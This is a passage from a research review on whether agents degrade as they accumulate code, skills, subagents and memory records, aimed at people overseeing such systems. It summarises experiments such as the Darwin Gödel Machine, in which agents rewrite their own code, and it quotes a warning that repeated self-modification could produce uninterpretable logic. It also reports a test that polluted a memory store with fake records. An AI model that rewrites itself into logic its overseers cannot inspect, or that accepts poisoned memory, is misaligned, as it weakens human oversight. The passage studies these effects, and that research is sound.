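$$\text{population size} \times \text{size of the working code} = 500 \times 497 \approx 250{,}000 \text{ nodes}.$$

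To test this, Langdon ran ten populations of only 50 programs each for up to 100,000 generations, expecting a limit of about 25,000 nodes. The median of the average tree size was 42,507, which is fairly close. But the limit is loose, because the largest trees reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes before the populations shrank again. The trees shrank enormously without any tidying up. Similarly, a fall in an agent's component count is poor evidence that anyone has cleaned it up.

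### What happens when the useless code goes

If introns protect working code, deleting them should do harm. Ratle and Sebag, in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, cite an earlier finding that pruning introns in every generation significantly lowers performance. They then tested whether introns are useful in themselves by removing crossover. Their method generates each population afresh from a stored set of probabilities, then raises the probabilities of the choices that the best programs share. Average program size stayed almost constant, whereas in ordinary genetic programming it rose exponentially. The best version of the method found the target physical law in 5 of 20 runs. This was only one problem, but the results suggest that introns are mainly useful as padding against crossover, and that a search without crossover can work without them.

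Parsimony pressure can do harm for a different reason. In *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018), Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues analysed a mild form of it, in which the shorter of two programs wins if their scores are equal. In one of their test problems, a tree earns a point for a variable only when it has, say, two more leaves in favour of that variable than against it. When a tree has no leaves for a variable, adding one in its favour earns nothing and makes the tree longer, so the rule discards the leaf before a second can be added. In their experiments, the search solved this problem without the rule.

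On another of their problems, which rewards ever larger majorities, the search succeeds with the rule but fails without it because the trees fill up with redundant leaves. A simple crossover that joins two whole trees, followed by trimming, solves both problems. An addition that does nothing now may become useful when combined with another part, and a rule based only on the current score doesn't distinguish it from junk.

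Bloat control often works well. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (Naik and Dabhi, 2013) compared four methods on six problems. The best method depended on the problem, and combining two of the methods worked better than using one of those two alone. Bloat control can also help when a language model writes the code. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) used a language model to evolve selection rules for genetic programming. The code grew excessively without bloat control, which kept the rules to about 50 lines and helped them improve faster.

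Banzhaf and Bakurov avoid the trade-off by pruning a copy. Their procedure finds subtrees that give the same output on the training data, replaces each large one with its smallest equivalent, and leaves the evolving original unchanged. A person can then read the small working program inside the large tree. A reviewer could try this with an agent, but as with debloating, the tests may miss a part that is needed only rarely. Banzhaf and Bakurov also point out that padding that protects a program from damage makes it hard to improve.

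### Agents that rewrite their own code

Self-modifying programs had this problem long before language models. EURISKO, a system from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who judged the output and removed unproductive rules by hand, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

The best-known modern example is the system described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. The Darwin version tests changes on coding benchmarks instead. It starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each step, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores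 and few children. The parent studies logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. The underlying language model never changes. After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20%. Its additions included finer editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best.

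At least part of the theory of bloat applies here. Useless features can spread by hitchhiking, because the code can grow without limit, the system selects on score with no penalty for length, and a child inherits its parent's entire codebase. Noise also helps useless features spread. The system first scores most agents on at most 60 tasks, and at a pass rate of 50% the standard error is then about six percentage points, so a feature that does nothing can easily look like an improvement.

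The theories that depend on crossover don't apply here, because each agent has one parent and a language model decides where to edit. Code that does nothing can't protect the rest of a program by absorbing cuts unless those cuts fall at random. The argument that programs grow because so many of the possible programs are long is also weaker, since it assumes a more or less random search. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that language models steer programs towards forms familiar from their training data, and those forms may be short or long.

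The Darwin Gödel Machine probably has a source of growth that classical genetic programming lacks. The size equation assumes that children are as long as their parents on average, which is true of crossover. But the Darwin Gödel Machine prompts every parent to add a new feature. If each feature added 50 lines and removed none, an agent ten edits from the start would be 500 lines longer than the first, even if selection ignored length. Lehman's law of continuing growth described a similar pattern in human programmers, who kept adding what users asked for.

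The successors change the selection rule or the kind of edit, which alters the pressures on the code. *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the archive and a very similar way of choosing parents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys 31 related systems, also lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Group-Evolving Agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, which favors code that tolerates further editing. In Langdon's trees, padding provided that tolerance, but clean code is probably easier for a language model to edit than padded code, so the same rule might keep these agents tidier.

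*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent learn from a relative in another lineage that attempted the same task. The agent studies the relative's behaviour and writes its own version instead of copying files, so this "hybridisation" differs from crossover in the old sense. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) decides what to keep without using benchmark scores. It makes several children with one focused change each, then inspects the changes and merges the compatible ones. Merging can add code by itself, so Tackett's result that programs don't bloat when selection ignores the score offers little reassurance here.

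Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic". Their main results show the agents' scores but not their code size, and nobody seems to have published measurements of code growth in the successors either.

The closest evidence comes from programs that language models evolve to solve a set problem, not from agents' own code. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein and Kotthoff, 2025) found that repeated prompting tends to produce more complex code, and that the added complexity sometimes hurts performance. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) measured 121 runs of 100 steps each. In the median run on mathematical tasks, the best program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program. On programming-contest tasks, which began with large programs, the length hardly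 changed. This growth is tiny compared with that of Langdon's trees, but the runs were also far shorter. Scores improved along the way, so some of the new code was presumably useful.

Program length also didn't show how much work was wasted. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five steps before. An agent that keeps deleting and rewriting the same code could have a steady line count.

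The growth of the Darwin Gödel Machine should be easy to measure, because its archive records every change. It would be harder to find out how much of the added code does nothing. Somebody would have to rerun the benchmark without each feature, and without combinations of features, enough times to distinguish real effects from noise.

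## Experiments that vary the number of tools, skills and subagents

To test whether extra components make an agent worse at its job, an experiment has to give the same agent the same tasks and change only the number of components. Old software and simulated evolution can't provide that test. Most experiments that do so vary the size of a skill library. In several, the agent gets worse as the library grows, but in one it gets steadily better, so it matters a lot how each researcher enlarged the library.

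### Adding skills that the task doesn't need

In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) used SkillsBench, a benchmark of 88 tasks in fields such as finance, data analysis and document processing. Each task comes with one to seven skills written by whoever wrote the task. They first gave an agent only the task's own skills, then repeated the task with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills. Every library included the task's own skills, but most of the skills in it belonged to other tasks. As usual, the agent saw only a skill's name and short description until it opened the skill.

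Song and Wei collected 2,545 runs from two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 38 combinations of task and model. The pass rate fell by 8 percentage points with 52 skills, 14 points with 102 and 21 points with 202. In one task the agent had to count coins in a Mario game, and the library held three skills for that purpose. The agent opened a different one, "video-frame-extraction", in all 26 runs, apparently because its description resembled the request more closely. Song and Wei named this skill shadowing, after the way a new variable in a program can hide an older one with the same name.

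They suspect that choosing the wrong skill does more damage than choosing the wrong tool. A wrong tool call often produces an error message because the inputs don't fit, whereas a wrong skill gives the agent plausible instructions for a different job, and nothing alerts it to the mistake.

### Splitting the loss in two

A large library could also do harm when the agent chooses correctly, if all the extra text makes it work less well. Song and Wei call this context overhead. To separate it from shadowing, they sorted the runs into three groups: those in which the agent opened only helpful skills, those in which it opened at least one other skill, and those in which it opened none. Write $\pi_E$ for the share of runs in group $E$ and $\rho_E$ for the pass rate within that group, with a star for the small library. The total fall in the pass rate is then

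$$\Delta = \underbrace{\sum_{E} \pi^{*}_{E}\,(\rho^{*}_{E}-\rho_{E})}_{\text{context overhead}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{E} (\pi^{*}_{E}-\pi_{E})\,\rho_{E}}_{\text{skill shadowing}} .$$

The first sum keeps the agent's choices fixed and changes only how well each kind of run goes, while the second changes the choices. The small library has no other skills to open, so its middle group is empty and drops out of the first sum.

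Here is an example with invented numbers. With the small library, the agent opens the right skill in 90 runs out of 100 and passes 60% of them. It opens nothing in the other 10 and passes 10% of those, which makes 55 passes in all. With the large library, it opens the right skill in 60 runs (passing 55%), a wrong one in 10 (passing 5%) and nothing in 30 (passing 10%), which makes 36.5 passes. The pass rate has fallen by 18.5 points. Context overhead accounts for $0.9 \times (60-55) = 4.5$ of them, and shadowing for

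$$(0.9-0.6)\times 55 + (0.1-0.3)\times 10 + (0-0.1)\times 5 = 14 .$$

The real estimates, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were as follows. Rounding explains why the first row doesn't quite add up.

| Skills in library | Total fall | Skill shadowing | Context overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 8 (2 to 15) | 3 (−1 to 7) | 6 (−11 to 22) |
| 102 | 14 (9 to 19) | 8 (2 to 15) | 6 (−11 to 23) |
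| 202 | 21 (15 to 27) | 14 (6 to 26) | 7 (−13 to 25) |

Shadowing grew with the library, and chance is unlikely to explain it at the two larger sizes. Song and Wei conclude that shadowing is the main cause of the loss. That is the best guess from these figures, but with an interval of −13 to 25, context overhead could be the larger cause. Even among runs in which the agent opened only helpful skills, the pass rate fell from 52% to 45%.

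The word "shadowing" also covers two different failures. With 202 skills, Haiku opened no skills in 66% of its runs, up from 19% with the small library, and it seldom opened a wrong one. Sonnet kept opening skills, but in 14% of runs at least one was wrong. The formula counts both failures as shadowing because both move runs out of the group that used only helpful skills. For Sonnet, the estimated effect of context overhead (11 points) was larger than that of shadowing (4 points), though neither was distinguishable from zero. The evidence that shadowing dominates therefore comes mostly from Haiku, the weaker model, and mostly from runs in which it opened no skills.

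### Doubts about the 21 points

In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, Zhang (2026) warns against treating 21 points as the typical fall in pass rate from a large library. Song and Wei kept a task only if each of its skills, used alone, raised the pass rate by at least four points. This rule was sensible, since an agent loses nothing by overlooking a useless skill, but it left 21 of the 88 tasks for Haiku and 17 for Sonnet. If the larger library made no difference on the excluded tasks, the average fall across all 88 would be about 6 points for Haiku and 3 for Sonnet. The *SWE-Skills-Bench* result, in which 92 of 98 public skills had no detectable effect, suggests that tasks whose skills don't help are common.

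Zhang also points out that Song and Wei don't state whether they used separate runs to select the tasks and to measure the fall. Suppose a skill does nothing and the agent passes half the time with or without it. In a small number of runs, the pass rate will often be four points higher with the skill by chance. If those runs are also used as the baseline, the pass rate will seem to fall in fresh runs, whatever the size of the library.

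The split also has a weakness, because the groups contain different tasks at different library sizes. When the library grew to 52 skills, the pass rate of runs in which the agent opened no skill rose from 12% to 27%. Irrelevant skills that the agent never opened are unlikely to have helped it. More likely, it had started to skip skills on easier tasks. Such changes in which tasks fall into each group could also hide or exaggerate context overhead.

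The table's interval for the total fall, 15 to 27 points, looks too narrow. Song and Wei also calculated a second interval for each model by resampling the tasks and then the runs within each task. It ran from 9 to 43 points for Haiku and from −11 to 41 for Sonnet. Combining those two gives roughly 6 to 36 points for both models together. The fall is probably real on these tasks, but its size is quite uncertain.

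### Is there a critical size?

If performance collapsed beyond some number of components, an overseer could use that number as a limit. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, reports such a collapse. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both old models by now, read a request and a list of 5 to 200 invented skills, and had to name the right one without doing the task. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to 20 skills and was about 20% at 200. Li fitted the curve

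$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1+(N/\kappa)^{\gamma}},$$

where $N$ is the number of skills, $\alpha$ the accuracy with a small library, $\kappa$ the size at which accuracy has halved, and $\gamma$ the steepness. The halving point was 84 skills for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o-mini.

Li compares the result to a phase transition, like water freezing, but the fitted curve for GPT-4o falls more gradually, from about 88% for 20 skills to 67% for 50, 42% for 100 and 20% for 200.

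The halving point may also result from how Li built the library. The 200 skills consisted of five variants in each of 40 categories, and the smaller libraries were random samples from them. A skill in a sample of 20 usually has no other variant from its category, while in the full set it always has four. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among the variants present would score about 83% with 20 skills, 61% with 50, 39% with 100 and 20% with 200, which is close to GPT-4o's curve. So the experiment may have measured how quickly near-duplicates accumulate, and a library of 200 distinct skills might have reduced accuracy much less.

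Li's next test supports this reading. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. Li then gave each skill a lookalike with a similar description but a different function. For example, a skill that adds numbers might sit beside one that averages them. One lookalike per skill lowered accuracy by 7 to 30 points, and two lowered it by 17 to 63. With ten skills and two lookalikes each, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o-mini 37%. Adding each skill's full instructions to the list, at lengths from about 30 to 300 tokens (a token is roughly a short word), did not clearly change accuracy. For an overseer, 30 skills with overlapping descriptions may be a worse sign than 100 skills with distinct ones.

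A much larger study also found little evidence of a critical size. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems*, tested 15 models on 1,141 real skills and recorded more than three million decisions. In every model, the accuracy of a single choice fell with the logarithm of library size, and the fit was very close ($R^2$ above 0.97). On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the library lowers accuracy by the same number of points, so a limit set anywhere on the curve is arbitrary. For example, going from 50 skills to 100 lowers accuracy as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

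As the libraries grew, the models first confused skills with their close neighbours, then with skills from other families, and eventually often chose what Chen and colleagues call "black-hole skills", whose descriptions are so general that they seem to fit everything. A likely example from Song and Wei's library is "senior-data-scientist", which the agent often opened in place of four specialised skills. One such description can affect many tasks, so it may matter more than dozens of unused narrow skills.

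Mistakes also compound when a task needs several skills. If an agent had a 90% chance of choosing each of five skills correctly in advance, it would get all five right 59% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that the probabilities multiplied roughly like this when models chose skills before doing any work. But completing one step correctly could make a difficult later choice about four times easier, so an agent that chooses skills as it works may do better than this calculation suggests.

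The evidence on tools is older and more limited, but it supports the same conclusion. Song and Wei cite a 2025 experiment by Gan and Sun in which a model chose the right tool more than 90% of the time from fewer than 30 candidates, but 13.6% of the time from 11,100.

### Agents that stop opening skills

Other models also often open no skills, as Haiku did. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) ran 82 SkillsBench tasks with three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. They kept the relevant skills in place and added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones from a public marketplace. With none added, the agents opened 73.6% of the relevant skills and opened no skills in 9.3% of runs. With 1,000 added, those figures were 27.4% and 51.6%. The agents rarely opened a wrong skill instead.

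The models still picked 73.9% of the relevant skills when Liu, Chen and Zhang showed them the same long list and asked only for a selection. They struggled because they had to choose skills while also reading files, planning commands and doing the task. A prompt that told the agents to consider skills before starting helped only partly. In one run, GLM-5 planned to load three skills by name but loaded only the first.

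In a further test on ten tasks, Liu, Chen and Zhang separated the effect of the list's length from that of its content by replacing the irrelevant entries with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. The agents opened 73.5% of the relevant skills with no extra entries, 63.9% with placeholders and 18.6% with readable irrelevant entries. Most of the drop came from the content of the descriptions, which make an entry look like something the agent might do. This is fairly direct evidence that an unused component can change an agent's behaviour. Zhang describes further evidence from a study by Tank and Nama, in which agents failed some tasks only when skills were available, even though they opened none of them. Tank and Nama ran each condition once, so luck may explain some of those failures.

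Task success fell less than skill use did. Adding 1,000 irrelevant skills lowered the share of tasks that an agent solved in at least one of three attempts from 51.6% to 38.6%, which was still above the 29% average with no skills.

With 100 irrelevant skills, GLM-5 opened far fewer of the relevant ones (a drop of 24.6 points), but its success rate barely moved, from 57.3% to 56.1%, because it often found another way to do the task. Someone who checked only results would have missed the drop in skill use. The share of runs in which an agent opens no skill may give earlier warning than its failure rate, and a harness can log it with little overhead.

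### A library that helped as it grew

Fan, Di and colleagues (2026) found the opposite curve in *Resource2Skill*. They used tutorial videos, code, articles and finished examples to build a separate skill library for each of seven domains, including spreadsheets, slides, web pages and 3D scenes. The complete libraries held between 312 and 996 skills. GPT-5.4 then attempted 80 tasks per domain, apparently in five of the seven domains, with increasingly large portions of the library.

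Scores rose with library size in every domain this test covered. The first 200 skills added between 3.1 points (music production) and 14.2 points (spreadsheets). Scores then levelled off but didn't fall, and going from 400 skills to the full library added at most 0.8 points.

Other models also graded the work, which is a possible weakness because GPT-5.4 judged everything except the music and may share the agent's tastes. However, the judge didn't know which system had produced each item, and human raters preferred work made with skills to work made without them in 85.5% of the judgements that weren't ties. The human ratings support the claim that the library helps, but not the exact shape of the curve.

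The agent in this experiment chose skills from a shortlist rather than the whole library. A keyword search made the shortlist, partly by using each skill's category, and a language model then chose from it or decided that nothing fitted. When Fan and colleagues replaced this with a plain list of text descriptions, scores fell by 2.5 to 8.2 points but stayed above those of an agent without skills. They also tested the agent with skills drawn at random from the library. It scored 58.0%, against 57.3% with no skills, so irrelevant skills did no measurable harm there.

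### How much better retrieval can repair

A good retrieval system chooses a few skills before the agent starts and shows it only those. *Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of giving GPT-5.2 Codex access to libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills, again on SkillsBench. With the whole library available, the average score was 32.5% at 200 skills, 26.0% at 500, 27.4% at 1,000 and 26.7% at 2,000. The score fell between 200 and 500 skills, then barely changed as the library quadrupled.

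Searching for the skills whose descriptions were closest in meaning to the task led to lower scores, between 20.7% and 23.8%, than showing the agent every skill. Such a search tends to find the main skill but miss the supporting skills it depends on. For example, the description of an earthquake analysis task may not mention the converter that the agent needs to read the data files.

Graph-of-Skills deals with this by recording in advance which skills produce inputs for other skills. For each task, it finds a few matching skills by meaning and keyword, follows the links back to the skills that supply their inputs, and returns at most eight skills. Scores were 32.1% with 200 skills, 31.4% with 500, 34.4% with 1,000 and 31.3% with 2,000, so the drop in scores with larger libraries almost disappeared. At 2,000 skills, the system also used 1.14 million tokens per task instead of 5.84 million.

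The direction in which the system followed the links mattered. With 1,000 skills, following them only forwards scored 25.3%, worse than ignoring them (29.3%). Liu, Li and colleagues ran each setting twice and didn't test single comparisons for significance, so a gap of two or three points means little. But their system also had the highest average score with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.7, and on a second benchmark of household tasks in a text simulation.

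Liu, Chen and Zhang found that even simpler remedies work. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, having the model choose up to five skills before starting raised GLM-5's success rate from 42.7% to 58.5%, slightly above its rate with no irrelevant skills. Combining search with selection by the model kept the average success rate of the three models at 50.4% with 10,000 irrelevant skills, compared with 51.6% with none. At 1,000 skills, searching by meaning alone also did better than showing the model every skill (46.5% against 38.6%). It did not in the Graph-of-Skills experiment, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to tell why.

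Grouping skills also helps. Li arranged 120 skills in 40 groups of three and had the model pick a group, then a skill within it. Accuracy rose from about 45% to more than 80% for GPT-4o-mini, and from about 63% to 72% for GPT-4o. Each group contained exactly the skills that resembled one another, which will seldom be true of real categories.

With all these remedies, the retrieval step can leave out a skill the agent needs, which can't happen when the agent sees the full list. In Liu, Chen and Zhang's tests with 1,000 irrelevant skills, the mixed method showed agents an average of 1.97 of the 2.52 relevant skills per task. Retrieval also makes the total number of skills less informative. Two agents with 2,000 skills each may behave very differently if one reads every description before each task and the other reads eight.

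### Why the results disagree

The experiments mostly answer different questions. Song and Wei, like Liu, Chen and Zhang, supplied every relevant skill from the start, so additional skills could only distract the agent. Their experiments measure the harm from that distraction. Fan and colleagues started from an empty library, so each new skill might be one the agent needed. Their experiment measures the benefit of covering more tasks minus the harm from distraction.

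Both effects fit into a simple estimate of the average gain from a library, which is roughly the chance that it contains the skill a task needs, times the chance that the agent then opens it, times the number of points the skill adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a skill adds 30 points. A library of 50 skills might cover 40% of tasks, and the agent might open the right skill 90% of the time, for a gain of 10.8 points. With 200 skills, coverage might rise to 80% and the chance of opening the right one fall to 70%, for a gain of 16.8. With 1,000, the figures might be 85% and 40%, and the gain would drop to 10.2. If retrieval kept the chance of opening the right skill at 70%, the gain with 1,000 skills would be 17.9, and the curve would level off as it did for Fan and colleagues. The example shows that the two kinds of result are compatible.

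Whether accumulation is a warning sign in a real agent therefore depends mainly on whether the new components cover new work. Fan and colleagues tested this directly by adding up to 100 skills to a library of 891. The average score rose by 0.7 points on ordinary tasks and by 21.6 points on tasks they had chosen because the library lacked the necessary skills. An agent that writes a skill after failing at something new is probably in the second situation, and one that saves its fortieth variation on the same report is in the first, but the component count rises by the same amount in both.

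The researchers assembled all of these libraries from skills that people had written or a pipeline had checked. An agent that builds up its own library by writing skills may add more duplicates and more skills that don't work.

### Do newer models still pay the penalty?

Most of the steepest losses come from models that are weak by the standards of late 2026. The most recent models tested with irrelevant skills are Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which Liu, Chen and Zhang ran on a subset of 37 tasks. The irrelevant skills affected all three as well. With 1,000 of them, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 30.9% of the relevant skills, down from 81.3%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, which suggests that it needed the skills less than weaker models did.

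That may not reassure a company whose agent relies on private procedures. A capable model can work out how to analyse a public dataset without help, but it can't work out which manager has to approve a refund if it never opens the skill that names the manager. Public benchmarks probably understate the penalty in such cases.

Some newer models are good at opening skills when few skills compete. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that each had one relevant skill and checked whether they opened it and followed it. In the Claude Code harness, Claude Opus 4.8 opened the skill in 94% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 97%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened it in only 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. When an agent ignores its skills, the cause may therefore be a poor match between model and harness rather than a cluttered library. After opening the skill, no combination of model and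 harness followed more than about 64% of the prescribed steps, weighted by importance, which limits what tidying the library could achieve.

Stronger models have come out since these experiments, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests on them. The trend suggests that their task success will drop less, but it is unclear whether they will open the right skills among a thousand.

### More subagents

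Unlike a skill, a subagent is another worker that uses part of the computing budget and has to exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations of single agents and teams on six benchmarks. Each configuration had about the same total reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. The number of turns grew as a power law of the number of agents, and what the paper calls "hybrid" teams took 44.3 turns, 6.2 times as many as a single agent.

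With the total fixed at 4,800 tokens, every message leaves fewer tokens for the work. Four agents would have 1,200 tokens each and ten would have 480, before sending any messages. The paper concludes that beyond three or four agents, each one has too few tokens left to reason with. This limit depends on the fixed budget. Holding the budget fixed is the right comparison for deciding how to divide a given number of tokens, but an operator who adds tokens for each new subagent may not reach the limit at the same number of agents.

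The researchers used an equation to predict performance from the model's ability, the task and the team's coordination. It explained only about 37% of the variation in data they hadn't used to fit it. The equation included a term for whether errors spread more in systems with many tools, but its estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in software development. It cites early evidence that more agents help, and several later studies in which the gains levelled off or reversed as teams grew. Possible explanations are that agents repeat each other's work, think too much alike, or spend more of their effort on coordination. According to the paper, researchers have rarely measured team size, coordination and performance together, which makes it hard to tell these explanations apart.

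Sometimes a team adds nothing from the start. Li took three teams of three or four GPT-4o-mini agents and rewrote each member's role as a skill for a single agent. Accuracy went from 94% to 92% on school mathematics and from 84% to 88% on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent used 54% fewer tokens and took half the time. Both versions scored 100% on a coding test, but Li checked only that the code was valid, not that it worked. A team can't be converted this way if its members need to work in parallel, hold private information or argue opposite sides.

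In all these experiments, a researcher designed the team in advance and every member had a job. Operators of long-running systems more often worry about subagents that an agent started for a temporary task and left running afterwards. None of these experiments varied the number of such subagents. An abandoned subagent still uses computing time and may still act, but it doesn't compete for the main agent's attention as an unused skill description does, so its effect on performance could range from none to serious interference.

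## Experiments that let an agent's memory grow

In most of the experiments on skills and subagents, researchers assembled the components before the agent started work. The agent itself adds to a memory store as it works, so a mistake in one task can become reference material for the next.

### How a record gets back into the prompt

After finishing a task, the agent saves a record, typically the request together with what it did. An encoder, which is a separate model, turns the request into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new request arrives, the harness encodes it in the same way, compares it with the stored vectors and copies the closest few records into the prompt as worked examples. The usual comparison is cosine similarity,

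$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

This search finds records of similar tasks, whether or not the agent did them correctly. Suppose the agent misreads a date format and saves the result. When a similar request comes in, the search returns that record, the agent copies the mistake, and the store now holds two wrong examples that later searches can find.

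Here is a simple model with invented numbers. The agent fails 20% of tasks when the example in its prompt is correct and 90% when the example is wrong. It starts with only correct records, so at first it fails 20% of the time. If it saves every result, the share of wrong records $b$ settles where

$$b = 0.9\,b + 0.2\,(1-b), \qquad b = \frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 67\%,$$

and the failure rate settles at the same 67%. If a filter rejected half of the wrong results and none of the correct ones, the failure rate would settle at about 35%, and a perfect filter would hold it at 20%. The number of records doesn't appear in the equation. A store of 500 records and one of 50,000 have the same long-run failure rate, provided the search is no more likely to return wrong records from one than from the other.

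### Saving everything against saving what worked

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested rules for storing memories on three agents. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records. It attempted 2,392 questions, with four records of its past tasks in each prompt. Another predicts a car's path and was tested on 2,000 traffic scenes, using one past record at a time. The third classifies attacks on internet-connected devices and was tested on 1,200 cases, using three past records at a time. The agents ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by today's standards, and started with 100 or 180 records in memory.

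The researchers compared a store that never changed with stores that grew under one of three rules: save every result, save the results a language model approved, or save only those that matched the correct answer. The last rule stood in for a careful human reviewer. The table gives success rates, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Rule | Hospital questions | Driving | Network attacks |
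|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Save everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Save if a model approves | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Save if correct | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Save if correct, then prune | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

The hospital agent did slightly worse when it saved everything than when it added nothing. Saving only correct results more than doubled its accuracy, even though the store grew tenfold. Two of the driving agent's rules produced stores of almost the same size (1,161 and 1,178 records) but success rates 14 points apart, so counting records would not have revealed the difference. The choice of rule hardly mattered for the network agent until the researchers used the correct answers, and even then the agent gained only about three points.

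A deployed agent has no answer key, so the results in the bottom two rows are closer to an upper limit than to what an operator should expect. The row with the approving model is more realistic, and in that row the driving agent did worse than it did with its original 180 records.

tianpan.co's *The Forgetting Problem* (2026) misreports the hospital result. It compares some 2,400 records at 13% accuracy with 248 records at 39%, and credits the improvement to storing less. The store of 1,012 records reached 39%, and the store of 248 reached 42.9%. Most of the improvement came from keeping wrong results out, which gained 26 points. Deleting three quarters of the remaining records then gained another four.

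Xiong and colleagues also tested the two halves of that pruning separately. One half deletes records that recent searches have rarely returned, which amounts to pruning idle components. In stores of correct results, it cut the hospital store from 1,012 records to 302 and the driving store from 1,178 to 467 without lowering either agent's success rate. The network agent's success rate fell by 1.5 points. Most idle records were therefore neither useful nor harmful. This makes sense because a record that no search returns never reaches the prompt, whereas the description of an unused tool does.

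The other half deletes a record if the agent has used it several times with poor results on average. When results were judged against the answer key, this raised success by about four points for the hospital and network agents and by one for the driving agent. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge threw out good records. Xiong and colleagues emphasize this idea more in their 2026 version, which describes the results of later tasks as free quality labels for stored records, though the labels are free only if somebody can tell whether those tasks went well.

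### Do agents copy their records?

Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles the one in a retrieved record, the agent's output closely resembles the output in that record. For every task, they measured how similar the new request was to the retrieved request and how similar the new output was to the retrieved output. The running averages of these two similarities rose together over the sequence of tasks in all three agents, and the pattern also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

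This is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Two similar traffic scenes call for similar driving, so the outputs would resemble each other even if the agent ignored its memory. Running averages also change smoothly, and any two that rise during the same run will be strongly correlated.

A further test answers most of this objection. The researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same records as before, but replaced the path stored in each record with the correct one. The agent did better with corrected records straight away, which would not have happened if it ignored its examples. When the agent saved everything, or everything a model approved, the gap between its results with original and corrected records widened as the run went on, as one would expect if errors were compounding. When it saved only good results, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly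 better with its own records than with the corrected ones.

Some records helped little even though they closely matched the new task. The agent's output didn't resemble the stored output, so the agent was apparently working without the example's help. Deleting records based on their past usefulness tended to remove these. A correct record can therefore be a poor example, and a check when the record is saved wouldn't catch that.

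### A store that grew without doing harm

In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) looked for the same decline in a stronger agent and didn't find it. The agent, running on gpt-5-mini, did household chores in a text simulation called ALFWorld and retrieved up to five past attempts per task. Reddy's method, TraceRetain, keeps at most 50 records and discards those with the lowest scores. The scores depend on features such as whether the attempt succeeded, how old the record is, how often the agent has retrieved it and how much it duplicates others.

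Memory clearly helped the agent, but the choice of which records to discard made no clear difference. Over 100 tasks, the agent solved an average of 86 without memory and 97.5 with a store that kept everything. With a limit of 50 records, the agent solved 96 to 97.5 using different versions of TraceRetain, and 96 when it discarded the oldest record. Over 200 tasks, it solved 192 with the unlimited store and 190 to 192 with the limited ones.

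Reddy then polluted the store by adding three fake failed attempts after every real record. After 100 tasks the unlimited store held 400 records, 75% of them fake, and the agent still solved 95 of the 100 tasks. The difference from its earlier result is small enough to be due to chance. The fakes had a clearer effect on retrieval precision, the share of retrieved records that were relevant to the task, which fell from 20.2% to 12.4%. The fakes carried the same task description as the real attempts, so the search ranked them among the best matches. Precision fell further, from 15.8% to 3.8%, when the store discarded its oldest records, but stayed at about 17% with the better version of TraceRetain.

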